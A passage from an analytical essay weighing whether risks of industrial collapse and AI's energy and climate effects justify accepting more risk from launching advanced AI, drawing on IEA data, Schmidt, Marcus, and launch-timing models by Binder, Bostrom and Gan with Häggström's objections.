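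Spread evenly over a century, 0.1 percent is about 0.001 percent a year, one hundredth of the 0.1 percent a year used for illustration in earlier sections. Anyone who accepts this lower figure should also expect much less benefit from developing AI before a collapse. Climate damage and the difficulty of making chips could justify a higher figure, but nothing in the research on recovery supports treating every collapse as permanent.

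### Delay and permanent loss

A delay of centuries is the more likely result of a collapse, though not a certain one. How bad that delay would be depends on whose interests count. For people alive now, a recovery in 500 years would be no better than none, since they would all be dead. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that if a good future had to include as many as possible of the people alive at the time, even a smooth transition eighty years later would count as an existential disaster for most of them. He left open whether anyone should accept that standard.

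The answer is very different for someone who gives equal weight to future generations. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a 3,700-year recovery would take less than a thousandth of one percent of that time. The collapse would still be one of the worst events in history because of the deaths and suffering, but it would not by itself deprive later generations of advanced AI.

Several collapses in a row could end the chance for good, which is a risk if society keeps rebuilding the conditions for its own collapse. Rodriguez thinks the Earth probably has enough resources for one recovery or even a few, but is much less sure about many. If each collapse left a 95 percent chance of recovery, the chance of recovering from ten in a row would be about 60 percent. It would be lower if each civilization burned more of the remaining coal.

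Survivors might also refuse to rebuild technology if they blamed it for the disaster. Rodriguez thinks this refusal is unlikely to last, because every surviving group would have to keep it up for thousands of years, and any group that rebuilt technology would become richer and stronger. A low birth rate is perhaps a more serious obstacle. Rodriguez assumes that the population would recover quickly, as populations did in past farming societies, but fertility is now falling in poor countries too, and survivors might keep some of the habits that caused the decline.

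### Would a second attempt at AI be safer?

If people regained the ability to build advanced AI after a collapse, they might handle it better or worse than people would today. There is almost no research on this, so the arguments rest on general reasoning.

A second attempt at building advanced AI might be slower. With less cheap energy and fewer chip factories, developers could not multiply the size of their training runs every year as companies do now, and researchers would have more time to study each generation of systems. Researchers might also have today's work on AI safety, including records of how earlier systems failed. Survivors of a technological disaster could be more willing to accept limits on dangerous research.

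Surviving records could also make a second attempt more dangerous. Today's researchers discovered their methods while computers were slowly becoming powerful enough to run them. If papers on AI survived, people in a rebuilt world would have the methods long before they had the chips. Once the chips returned, capabilities might rise much faster than they have this time, leaving less opportunity to find problems in weaker systems first.

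Politics could push in the same direction. A world recovering from collapse might consist of states that had fought over food and fuel, distrusted each other, and had no tradition of joint agreements. Rulers who gained power during the collapse could build AI to stay in power. But if one region industrialized centuries before the rest, it would have no close rival and less reason to rush AI development.

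The cause of the collapse would probably affect how cautious survivors were about AI. Survivors of an AI disaster would have the clearest warning, if they knew what had happened. Survivors of a nuclear war or a famine would have learned to fear something else, and might welcome AI as a way to recover faster.

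## Whether AI would ease the limits or tighten them

Advanced AI might one day ease the pressures on industrial society, but for now it adds to them, because data centers use electricity, water and metals. Supporters of rapid development often reply that AI will relieve more pressure than it adds. Eric Schmidt made this argument bluntly in a remark about climate change.

### Schmidt's bet

Schmidt spoke in October 2024 at an AI summit in Washington, according to TechSpot. ITPro's *‘We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway’* reports that he mentioned some ways to save energy, such as better battery materials and power lines that lose less electricity, but predicted that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp them. When the interviewer asked whether those needs could be met without breaking climate goals, Schmidt said the world would miss the goals anyway because "we're not organized to do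 it". He added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

The remark compresses an argument with five steps:

1. AI will need far more energy than efficiency measures can save.
2. The world will miss its climate goals with or without AI.
3. Holding AI back would therefore not rescue the goals.
4. AI may find a solution to climate change.
5. Betting on AI is therefore better than constraining it.

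Even if the first three steps are right, further emissions still do harm after a goal is missed. Governments chose their goals as points on a continuous scale, and the damage grows with every tenth of a degree. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century, according to *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’ is ‘turbocharging’ electrification* (Evans, 2026). Both that and 2.6°C would miss the 1.5°C goal, but 2.6°C would do more harm.

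The argument's last step also leaves out the option of developing AI while limiting its environmental harm. A commentary in Project Syndicate, written just before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, proposed that owners of large data centers disclose their local emissions, pay a tax on them and include renewable power in new sites. Such rules would make AI somewhat more expensive, but research on it would continue.

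Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, replied to Schmidt in *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, pointing out that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI companies. A stake does not make an argument wrong, but it matters more for a bet than for a forecast, because if AI failed to solve the climate problem, Schmidt could still profit from the companies while most of the damage would fall on other people. Marcus wants independent scientists to estimate the odds and the costs, and wants society to decide rather than a few billionaires.

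Marcus also doubts that the benefits justify the environmental harm. In 2024 he argued that the promised breakthroughs in physics, medicine and batteries had not arrived, and that chatbots still failed at simple river-crossing puzzles. The point about puzzles is out of date, since AI models now solve very hard problems in mathematics. The point about breakthroughs still has some force, because solving those problems does not cut emissions. He also warned that ever larger models could increase the environmental harm by "many orders of magnitude", but current projections are much lower.

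### What AI uses now

The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives the most complete figures. Data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* puts world consumption at 28,600 terawatt-hours, so data centers used about 1.7 percent of it. That includes email, video and all other computing as well as AI. Data centers as a whole used 17 percent more electricity than the year before, and those built for AI used 50 percent more. The agency expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of world demand.

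Generating that electricity released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, according to the IEA's *AI and climate change*, or 0.5 percent of all emissions from burning fuel. The 2026 report projects about 350 million tonnes in 2035, and RiEnergia reports that the agency projects 500 million if AI grows very rapidly. Data centers are a small source of emissions but one of the few still growing.

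These totals leave out backup generators and the emissions from making chips and constructing buildings. The companies' own reports suggest that the emissions from chips and buildings are large. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google used 37 percent more electricity in 2025 and that its emissions rose 18 percent, mostly because of the manufacture of AI hardware. Google's direct emissions and those from its electricity together fell by 2 percent because the company bought so much clean power, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* reports that Google's total emissions are now more than 80 percent above their 2019 level, although the company had pledged to halve its operational and some supply-chain emissions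 by 2030.

Microsoft's emissions rose 25 percent, from 16 to 20 million tonnes, according to Day (2026), in *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom*. ESG Dive reports that emissions from purchased electricity grew from 2 to 13 percent of Microsoft's total, or from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes. That increase makes up more than half of the overall rise. Part of the rise is due to accounting, because in the same year Microsoft stopped buying certificates from existing renewable plants, which had lowered its reported emissions without adding clean power. Its earlier figures were therefore too low, and the real increase was probably smaller than 25 percent. Amazon reported a 16 percent rise, according to *Microsoft’s AI expansion boosts carbon emissions 25% despite renewable progress*.

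Google's water consumption grew by 34 percent in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 billion liters), more than double the 2021 level. That would supply about 380,000 people at 300 liters a day each, roughly what an American uses at home. This is tiny on a world scale, but a cluster of data centers can strain a district's water supply. People in Johor, a center of the industry in Malaysia, protested about this in February, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* counts projects that returned 7.7 billion gallons to nature, about 78 percent of the company's freshwater use. Those projects help people near a data center only if the projects are in the same river basin.

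### What AI might save

Estimated savings from AI are much larger than its emissions, but nearly all the estimates come from models. The IEA's 2025 estimate assumes no new discoveries and adds up the savings from existing uses of AI, such as controlling heating and cooling in large buildings, which can cut their energy use by around 10 percent, and choosing better routes for vehicles, which can save 5 to 10 percent. If companies and households adopted these tools widely, the world would emit 1,400 million tonnes less carbon dioxide in 2035. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated": IEA report* (2025) puts the saving at about 5 percent of energy-related emissions that year. Together the two figures imply energy-related emissions of roughly 28,000 million tonnes in 2035, compared with 35,000 million from burning fuel in 2024, so the estimate seems to assume a large fall from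 other causes.

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reached a figure two to four times higher from only three sectors: electricity, meat and dairy, and cars and other light vehicles. They rated each low-carbon product on its price, appeal and how easily people can get it. They converted the ratings into a market share using an S-shaped curve, based on the history of similar products, that rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. Then they judged how far AI would improve the ratings by 2035 and read the new market share off the curve. The result depends heavily on those judgments, and the underlying data are not public.

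Electricity accounts for 1,800 million tonnes of the yearly saving. Stern and colleagues assume that AI could raise the output of existing solar and wind farms by up to 20 percent through better forecasting and grid management. That seems high, because AI can reduce wasted power but cannot increase the sunlight or wind available to the farms.

Food accounts for 900 to 3,000 million tonnes, and the upper figure is more than half of the highest total. To reach 3,000 million, substitutes would have to win up to half of the meat and dairy market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 percent without AI. AI would have to find proteins with better taste and texture and make them as cheap as every ordinary meat and dairy product. Light vehicles account for the remaining 500 to 600 million tonnes, mostly through car sharing.

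Google's estimate is the only one for a past year. The company calculates that nine of its products, including thermostats, route planning and Waymo's driverless taxis, helped other people avoid 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025. That is about three times Google's own emissions, according to its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. But nobody can observe what users would have done without the products, so this figure is also partly modelled.

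| Estimate | Saving | Baseline | Assumed adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA (2025) | 1,400 million tonnes in 2035 | Projected emissions for 2035 | Wide use of existing tools |
| IEA (2026) | 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 percent of final consumption | World energy use | Companies overcome the barriers to wider use |
| Stern and colleagues | 3,200 to 5,400 million tonnes in 2035 | Governments carry out their announced climate pledges | AI greatly speeds up the switch to new foods and electric cars |
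| Google | 41 million tonnes in 2025 | The same year without nine products | Actual users |

Stern and colleagues' baseline assumes that governments keep their pledges, but Schmidt expects them to fail. If governments broke their pledges, AI's savings could be larger, because there would be more coal power to replace, or smaller, because AI would have fewer solar and wind farms to manage.

AI lowers emissions overall if the reductions people actually achieve with it exceed the emissions from data centers. The IEA puts the potential reduction at 1,400 million tonnes and data center emissions at 350 million, so people would have to achieve more than 25 percent of the potential for AI to lower emissions overall. Stern and colleagues put data center emissions at 400 to 1,600 million tonnes. With their smallest potential reduction and largest emissions, people would have to achieve more than 50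 percent, and with their largest potential reduction and smallest emissions, only about 7 percent.

Reaching 25 percent is possible but far from certain. In 2025, the IEA found "no momentum" toward wide adoption and warned that the total effect could be marginal. In its 2026 survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Policies that open the data such tools need cover only 10 percent of world electricity consumption. Meanwhile, companies more than tripled the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers in 18 months. Even full adoption would cut emissions by far less than climate goals require.

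### The rebound effect

People tend to use more of something when it becomes cheaper, so a gain in efficiency often saves less than an engineer would expect. This is the rebound effect. Suppose AI performs N tasks and each needs an amount of energy e, so that total energy is E = N·e. If the price of a task falls in proportion to e, and each 1 percent fall in price raises use by about ε (epsilon) percent, then N is proportional to e^(−ε), and

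E ∝ e^(1−ε)

When the energy per task halves, total energy use also halves if ε is 0, because people run the same number of tasks as before. Total use falls by only 29 percent if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and rises by 41 percent if ε is 1.5.

AI looks like an extreme case. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, while electricity use in AI-focused data centers rose by half in 2025. These figures imply that AI did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of constant difficulty. Efficiency did not cause all of that growth. Electricity is a small part of the price of AI, and people also used AI more because it became more capable. Major providers reported three times as many users.

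Many users also moved to tasks that take more energy. Answering every ordinary internet search with a short AI text would take less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of the electricity data centers use. Generating video, or having an AI agent work through a long assignment, can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short answer. In slides based on the IEA's work, also titled *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) attributes the expected growth in AI's energy use to these newer tasks.

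Rebound can also cancel savings in other industries. The IEA gives the example of driverless cars drawing passengers away from public transport. Google counts Waymo's driverless taxis as a saving, but that depends on whether their passengers would otherwise have driven, taken a bus or stayed at home. Stern and colleagues left both harmful and helpful rebound effects out of their estimate.

The largest rebound could come from economic growth. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boom would raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 percent in 2035. If AI's savings reached the full 13 exajoules, or 3 percent, growth would cancel at least a third of them and possibly all. Data centers' own consumption, about 3.4 exajoules in 2030, would add to demand. Together, these estimates range from a net saving of about 5 exajoules to a net increase of about 8, so even the direction of AI's effect on energy use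 is uncertain. Emissions could still fall if the extra energy were clean, and the IEA concludes that energy policy and technology matter much more than an AI boom.

### Is the missing thing knowledge?

Whether AI can ease a limit depends on what people lack. Sometimes they do not know how to solve the problem. In other cases they know how, but have not agreed to do it, paid for it or built it. AI helps most directly with missing knowledge. Suppose a solution takes K years of research and then C years of agreement, financing and construction. If AI makes research s times faster, the total time is

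T = K/s + C

If a 20-year wait consists of ten years of research and ten years of other work that AI doesn't speed up, AI that makes research ten times faster would shorten the wait to 11 years. Even infinitely fast research would shorten it only to 10.

The main obstacle to fusion power is missing knowledge, including how to keep extremely hot gas stable for long periods and which materials can survive next to it. Customers are already waiting. Google has agreed to buy 200 megawatts from Commonwealth Fusion Systems, about a fifth of the power the largest AI site can now supply to its hardware. AI that solved the remaining physics and engineering problems could therefore make a real difference.

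Fusion would still take a long time to matter. If the first plants supplied 1 gigawatt and capacity then doubled every two years, they would need about 17 years to supply a tenth of the electricity the world uses today. Even small modular reactors, which use the much older technology of fission, take years to deploy. By the end of 2025 data center companies had agreements for 45 gigawatts of them, but the IEA does not expect the first projects to operate until around 2030.

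Battery research also suits AI, because chemists have far more possible materials than they can test. GNoME, a Google DeepMind program, has proposed more than 2 million crystal structures, over 45 times as many as scientists had previously identified. Chemists must still make the promising materials and check that they survive thousands of charges, and companies must build factories to produce them. Stern and colleagues estimate that cheaper batteries and better-placed chargers could raise the adoption of electric vehicles by 25 to 28 percentage points by 2035, which would cut emissions by only 200 million tonnes a year. A battery made from common elements would also slow the depletion of scarce metals.

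**Power grids.** Engineers already know how to build power lines, but equipment, permits and labor are in short supply. Kauf lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the bottlenecks, with waits that can last years. About half of the carbon-free capacity Microsoft has contracted is still in the planning stages, according to S&P Global (2026). AI can help operators run existing lines closer to their limits and detect faults before they cause blackouts, which makes some new construction less urgent.

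For now, AI is probably making the grid shortage worse. Data centers compete with homes, factories and wind farms for equipment, and some developers are building their own gas plants because they cannot wait for a grid connection. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plants to supply data centers by 2030. But AI companies also bring money, and some clean energy plants might not exist without their contracts. Technology companies signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and Google alone contracted for more than 12 gigawatts of clean energy.

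What emissions policy lacks is mostly agreement between governments. At the UN climate talks in Antalya in November 2026, they failed to adopt a goal of 35 percent electrification by 2035. Evans reports that the IEA still sees a way to bring warming back to 1.5 degrees by 2100, after a peak of 1.7 degrees, and that its scenario starts from today's energy system. The IEA's director, Fatih Birol, credits the oil shock with speeding up the switch to electricity this year. Many governments now want to depend less on imported fuel, and this change in their interests didn't require any discovery.

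Schmidt is pessimistic because the world is "not organized" to meet its goals, which is a failure of cooperation. But AI, his remedy, mainly produces knowledge. The Project Syndicate commentary similarly objects that even if advanced AI arrived within five years and delivered fusion or better solar cells, people would still have to settle the political and economic conflicts that already hold back existing technology.

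A defender of Schmidt could answer that better technology reduces the need for agreement. If clean energy is the cheapest option, countries will choose it out of self-interest, without a treaty. This reply is strong for products that are still expensive, such as some meat substitutes, but weaker for electricity. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have very little effect on how fast people adopt solar and wind power, because both are already cheap and attractive. The remaining task is largely to connect them to the grid.

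### Which benefits need advanced AI

Most of the quantified savings do not depend on advanced AI. The IEA counts only existing tools, and Google's nine products are already on the market. GNoME and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are specialized programs that cannot do most human jobs. Governments could halt the training of ever larger models and still let companies use all of these tools. The benefits therefore support wider use of existing AI, which would require skills, data and better equipment, but give little reason to hurry toward advanced AI.

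Marcus made a similar distinction in 2024, arguing that specialized systems might help the climate while chatbots took most of the funding and electricity. He quoted the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who said large language models "are not the AI we need to address climate change". That distinction has since become less clear, because general models now write software and do advanced mathematics, so they can help researchers build the specialized tools. But they cannot yet do science independently, as they would have to for Schmidt's bet to succeed on a large scale.

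Advanced AI could do more for fusion and materials, because it could plan whole research programs and run many of them at once. The gain would depend on how much of the research is thinking, since experiments on a fusion reactor or a battery take time however quickly AI analyzes the results. Recovering phosphorus from soil also requires new knowledge, but phosphate ore will probably last until about 2200, so researchers have many decades to try specialized tools first.

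Population decline is the limit that advanced AI would relieve most directly. AI that could do nearly all research would make up for the shrinking number of researchers and remove or greatly raise the ceiling on knowledge in Jones's model. Narrow tools could not fully replace the missing people. But the decline is slow, so advanced AI would not have to arrive by 2030 to provide this benefit.

Advanced AI might also help construction if it could control capable robots, which could make transformers and string power lines where workers are scarce. The first effect, though, would probably be a further rise in demand for electricity and metals. Permits and land disputes would remain. An advanced AI could also advise governments on policy, as researchers already do with simpler methods. One team used machine learning to compare about 1,500 climate policies in 41 countries and find those that cut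 emissions most. Governments could still ignore the advice. AI could overcome their disagreement by itself only if someone gave it the power to overrule them, which would itself be dangerous.

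## How much AI risk a closing window justifies

The argument's fifth assumption is that hurrying is worth the added danger. Testing it means weighing the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of launching. Geoengineering involves the same trade-off. It might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, but a botched attempt could cause its own catastrophe, so a government would have to decide whether more time to prepare is worth more years of warming.

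### The best moment to launch

Binder's 2021 model treats the launch of advanced AI as a single event that people can trigger whenever they like. Each year carries a small chance h of some other catastrophe that permanently ends humanity's prospects, so the probability of getting through t years is e^(−ht). A launch today would fail, just as permanently, with probability r₀. Safety research lowers that risk at a rate λ (lambda), so after t years it is r₀e^(−λt). If a successful launch removes the other dangers for good, the chance that everything goes well is

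P(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − r₀e^(−λt))

Call the launch risk at any moment r. Waiting one more year lowers it by about λr. The year also carries a chance h of catastrophe, but this loses something only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is h(1 − r). Waiting is worthwhile as long as λr is larger than h(1 − r). The two are equal when the launch risk has fallen to

r\* = h/(h + λ)

The best plan is to launch at that moment, which comes after

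t\* = ln(r₀/r\*)/λ

years, or at once if r₀ is already below r\*. The starting risk affects how long people should wait but not how much risk they should finally accept.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 10 percent risk and λ is 0.1, so the risk falls by roughly a tenth each year. If h is 0.1 percent a year, then r\* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent, and the wait is about 23 years.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk | Chance of avoiding other catastrophes until then | Chance that everything goes well |
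|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 99.0% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 1.0% | 97.7% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 0.07% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

Launching AI at once is about as bad as waiting a century. Launching ten years before or after the best date is less than one percentage point worse than launching on it.

If safety research made no progress, λ would be zero and r\* would be 100 percent. Launching immediately would then be better than waiting at any risk short of certain failure, because a constant hazard would eventually destroy humanity. This holds only if nothing else, such as better treaties or vaccines, ever reduces the hazard, and if AI does remove it. If either condition is in doubt, the acceptable risk is lower than the formula gives.

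Binder also points out that a government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction in a nuclear war would put 0.01 in place of h and accept a launch risk of about 9 percent, nine times the best level for humanity. Binder worries that publishing a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cut the launch risk from 30 percent to 8 percent, this government would launch at once. But without the technique it would still launch about 12 years later, at a risk of 9 percent, so the technique does harm only if other countries would have used those 12 years to reach an agreement or find something safer.

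### What a danger of collapse adds

In the example, h covers every permanent catastrophe except those caused by AI or by the collapse of industrial society. Including collapse means adding to h the yearly chance of collapse multiplied by the share of collapses that would be permanent. Collapses that people recover from don't count, because the model is only about whether a good future eventually arrives.

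| Yearly chance of collapse | Share of collapses that are permanent | Total hazard per year | Acceptable launch risk | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.10% | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 0.2% | One in ten | 0.12% | 1.2% | 21 years |
| 0.4% | One in ten | 0.14% | 1.4% | 20 years |
| 0.2% | All | 0.30% | 2.9% | 12 years |

The risk of permanent collapse is the chance of collapse multiplied by the share of collapses that are permanent, so doubling either has the same effect. In practice, permanence matters more because people disagree about it more. The hazard is 20 times higher if Hoyle was right that nobody could rebuild than under the 0.1 percent estimate of permanent collapse, which assumes that people would usually recover. Evidence that a collapse is likely therefore adds little support to the argument from a closing window without evidence that nobody could rebuild. If the 0.1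 percent risk is spread evenly over a century, it brings the best launch date forward by about five weeks.

A closing window is a much stronger reason to accept AI risk if safety research is slow. The next table keeps the starting risk at 10 percent and varies λ.

| Rate of safety progress (λ) | Best wait with no collapse | One collapse in ten permanent | Every collapse permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
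| 0.02 | 37 years | 28 years | Launch now |
| 0.1 | 23 years | 21 years | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 7.8 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |

The last two columns assume a 0.2 percent yearly chance of collapse. In the top row, assuming that every collapse is permanent changes the advice from waiting 37 years to launching immediately. In the bottom row, it shortens the wait by about two years. λ is the number people know least about. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe.

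Launching too early can also reduce the chance of success more than waiting too long. Suppose λ is 0.1 and every collapse is permanent. The best wait is then 12 years, which gives a 93.6 percent chance of success. People who wrongly believed that collapse was no threat would wait 23 years and have a 92.4 percent chance. People who panicked and launched at once would have a 90 percent chance. They would lose 3.6 percentage points, three times the 1.2 points lost by waiting too long.

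### A known deadline

A hazard gives people the same reason to hurry every year, because the catastrophe could happen at any time. If they knew instead that the window would close in exactly 40 years, launching in year 5 would make them no safer from the closure than launching in year 39. In the main example, they should launch after 23 years, just as they would with no deadline. If the window closed in 15 years, they should use nearly all of that time and launch at a risk of 2.2 percent. Their chance of success would be 96.3 percent, compared with 90 percent if they launched now.

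A deadline is a reason to have the technology ready in time. If advanced AI takes 10 years to build and the window closes in 15, development has to start within five years. But the system may not have to be launched by the deadline. If the resource limit stopped people from making new chips but left existing ones running, they could finish the system before the deadline and keep testing it afterward.

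An uncertain deadline combines the two cases. If people knew only that the window was equally likely to close in any year between 30 and 50 years from now, the extra hazard would be zero for 30 years, then start at 5 percent a year and rise steeply. In the main example, people would still launch after 23 years, before the extra hazard began.

Most limits on industrial society, such as phosphorus depletion and population decline, are like distant deadlines with uncertain dates. If advanced AI became available in 2040, Erdil's median date, and people waited 23 years to launch it, they would launch in 2063. Even under the lower population forecast, the world's population would then have been shrinking for only seven years. Sudden collapse is the only danger that poses roughly the same risk every year, so the case for hurrying depends mainly on how likely collapse is and how permanent it would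 be.

Gan shows how a developer could use the time before a much nearer deadline, the point when a rival catches up. In his scenario, the rival would need about a year, so the leading lab can reach each stage of development up to 12 months later than it would at full speed. The lab first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power has quadrupled during the year, this path takes one eighth of that power instead of half, and much of the rest can go to more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent at full speed, an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, to 8 percent if safety research is reasonably productive.

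Gan's scenario limits the danger allowed in any month. To stay under that limit, the lab must cut the hazard of its final model by a factor of 57. At the assumed productivity of safety research, this takes at least 17 months with all the lab's computing power, and the lab has 30 months in total. If the research were less than about 57 percent as productive as assumed, the lab could not meet both the limit and the deadline. It would have to accept more danger or let the rival catch up. People facing a closing window would have a similar choice, and the right answer would again depend on whether the loss was permanent. Missing the window might be worse than a risky launch if the chance never returned, but not if people could try again a few centuries later.

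### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports far more haste than Binder's model, mainly because Bostrom takes a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. The aim is to maximize their expected years of life, so humanity's survival matters only as far as it affects them.

The simplest version compares launching at once with never launching. People now alive have on average about 40 years left. With medicine developed by superintelligence, Bostrom supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, for as long as they lived. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, it increases life expectancy when

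(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 percent. The threshold depends on how much life people would gain. If superintelligence extended the 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent figure is widely quoted, but it applies only if people can never wait. Bostrom's second model allows them to, and has almost the same structure as Binder's. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before AI, 1/40 or 2.5 percent, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

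(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + λ)

With λ at 0.1, that is about 19 percent. In the main example, where Binder's rule meant waiting 23 years for the risk to fall from 10 percent to 1 percent, people would launch immediately. The two models give different results because Binder's h is the chance that humanity as a whole is lost, while m₀ is the chance that an individual dies.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

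| Yearly fall in launch risk | 5% starting risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best when the risk is high and safety research makes moderate progress. If progress is very slow, people die during a wait that adds little safety, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, distant centuries of life are worth less, so people should take less risk to get them. With a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 1 percent a year, this discount changes the best plan from launching the AI now to waiting 29 years. If life after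 the launch would be twice as good as life today, most waits become shorter again.

Bostrom's best-known advice comes from a model in which the rate of safety progress changes over time. Until advanced AI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. After that, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first 16 months would nearly halve the risk, taking a starting risk of 20 percent to about 10. The best plan is to launch after those 16 months if the starting risk is 20 or 50 percent, and to wait just over six years if it is 80 percent or more.

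The paper sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," meaning reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before using it at full scale. In another scenario, advanced AI is five years away and carries a 20 percent risk. If developers could shorten those five years at will, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and then pause for about 16 months. This works because a year of research on the finished system improves safety much more than a year of research before it exists.

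Using safety tests to decide when to launch could work better than fixing any date in advance. When Bostrom adds a test that dangerous systems usually fail, the best plan is to launch or wait depending on the results. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduce the average launch risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at slightly higher risk. Testing helps only if developers are willing to stop when a system fails.

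### Why a resource deadline adds little

Bostrom's results come from aging, not the state of industrial society. If we add a 0.2 percent yearly chance of collapse to the 2.5 percent death rate, and assume a collapse would kill everyone now alive, the acceptable launch risk rises only from 19 to 21 percent. With a 50 percent starting risk and λ at 0.1, the best wait falls from 9.5 years to 8.8. In Binder's model, adding the same chance of collapse cut the wait from 23 years to 12.

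If people did not age and died only at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds or in a collapse, the acceptable risk would be about 2 percent. Someone who cites Bostrom to show that dwindling resources justify a 20 percent risk is therefore relying on an argument about medicine.

The 2.5 percent death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the world's population. A constant rate of 2.5 percent gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it is more than three times the present death rate, because most people alive today are young and will die later. With the present death rate in the formula and λ at 0.1, the acceptable launch risk today is about 6 percent instead of 19. It would rise as today's population aged. In the main example, where the risk starts at 10 percent,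 the best plan would then be to wait a few years. This correction makes the case for launching at once much weaker, though there is still a case for eventually accepting a substantial risk.

People's interests also differ by age and health. With λ at 0.1, the formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of about 50 percent, and someone with sixty years left about 14 percent. Bostrom argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

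### Objections to Bostrom's models

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström first objects that Bostrom's paper leaves out future generations. Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that the distant future matters, but this paper defers that perspective to later research that he may never do. Häggström thinks an author is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially when politicians or AI executives might take the results literally.

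Answering similar objections on LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not defend the person-affecting perspective as correct, or as the one he holds overall. He regards it as one part of a more complicated moral view and thinks it is worth working out what each part implies. That is a reasonable defense of the mathematics, but it weakens the advice, because the benefit of rushing to build the system, unlike the benefit of pausing once it exists, depends on whose lives count. If future generations matter and the outside hazard is 0.1 percent a year, a year of research that cuts the launch risk by 5 percent is worth taking unless that risk is already below about 2 percent.

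Even a little concern for later generations justifies a much longer wait in the model. One LessWrong reader tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might live after them. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. From a purely person-affecting perspective, people should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 19 percent. If they accept a 10 percent loss of life expectancy, they can wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of 6 percent, which is about two thirds lower.

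Häggström also objects that the models measure well-being and ignore most of what people want. He thinks few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. Many care about their descendants or about humanity continuing after them. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but argues that its effects largely cancel out, because grandparents want their grandchildren to be safe and grandchildren want their grandparents to live. His argument leaves out people who are not yet born. Some readers added that a powerful AI, or the people controlling it, could make many lives worse than death. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

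Consent is a separate problem. A patient chooses whether to have heart surgery, but a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. Häggström thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. He doesn't demand unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom told a reader who made a similar complaint that studying the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal process. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a gamble can be good for the average person without anyone having the right to take it on that person's behalf.

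The objection most relevant to the numbers, from LessWrong user DaystarEld, is that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely an effective treatment for aging is over the next few decades without superintelligence. Bostrom admits that such a treatment could push the best launch date back considerably. Because he doesn't estimate its likelihood, his main results in effect assume it won't happen.

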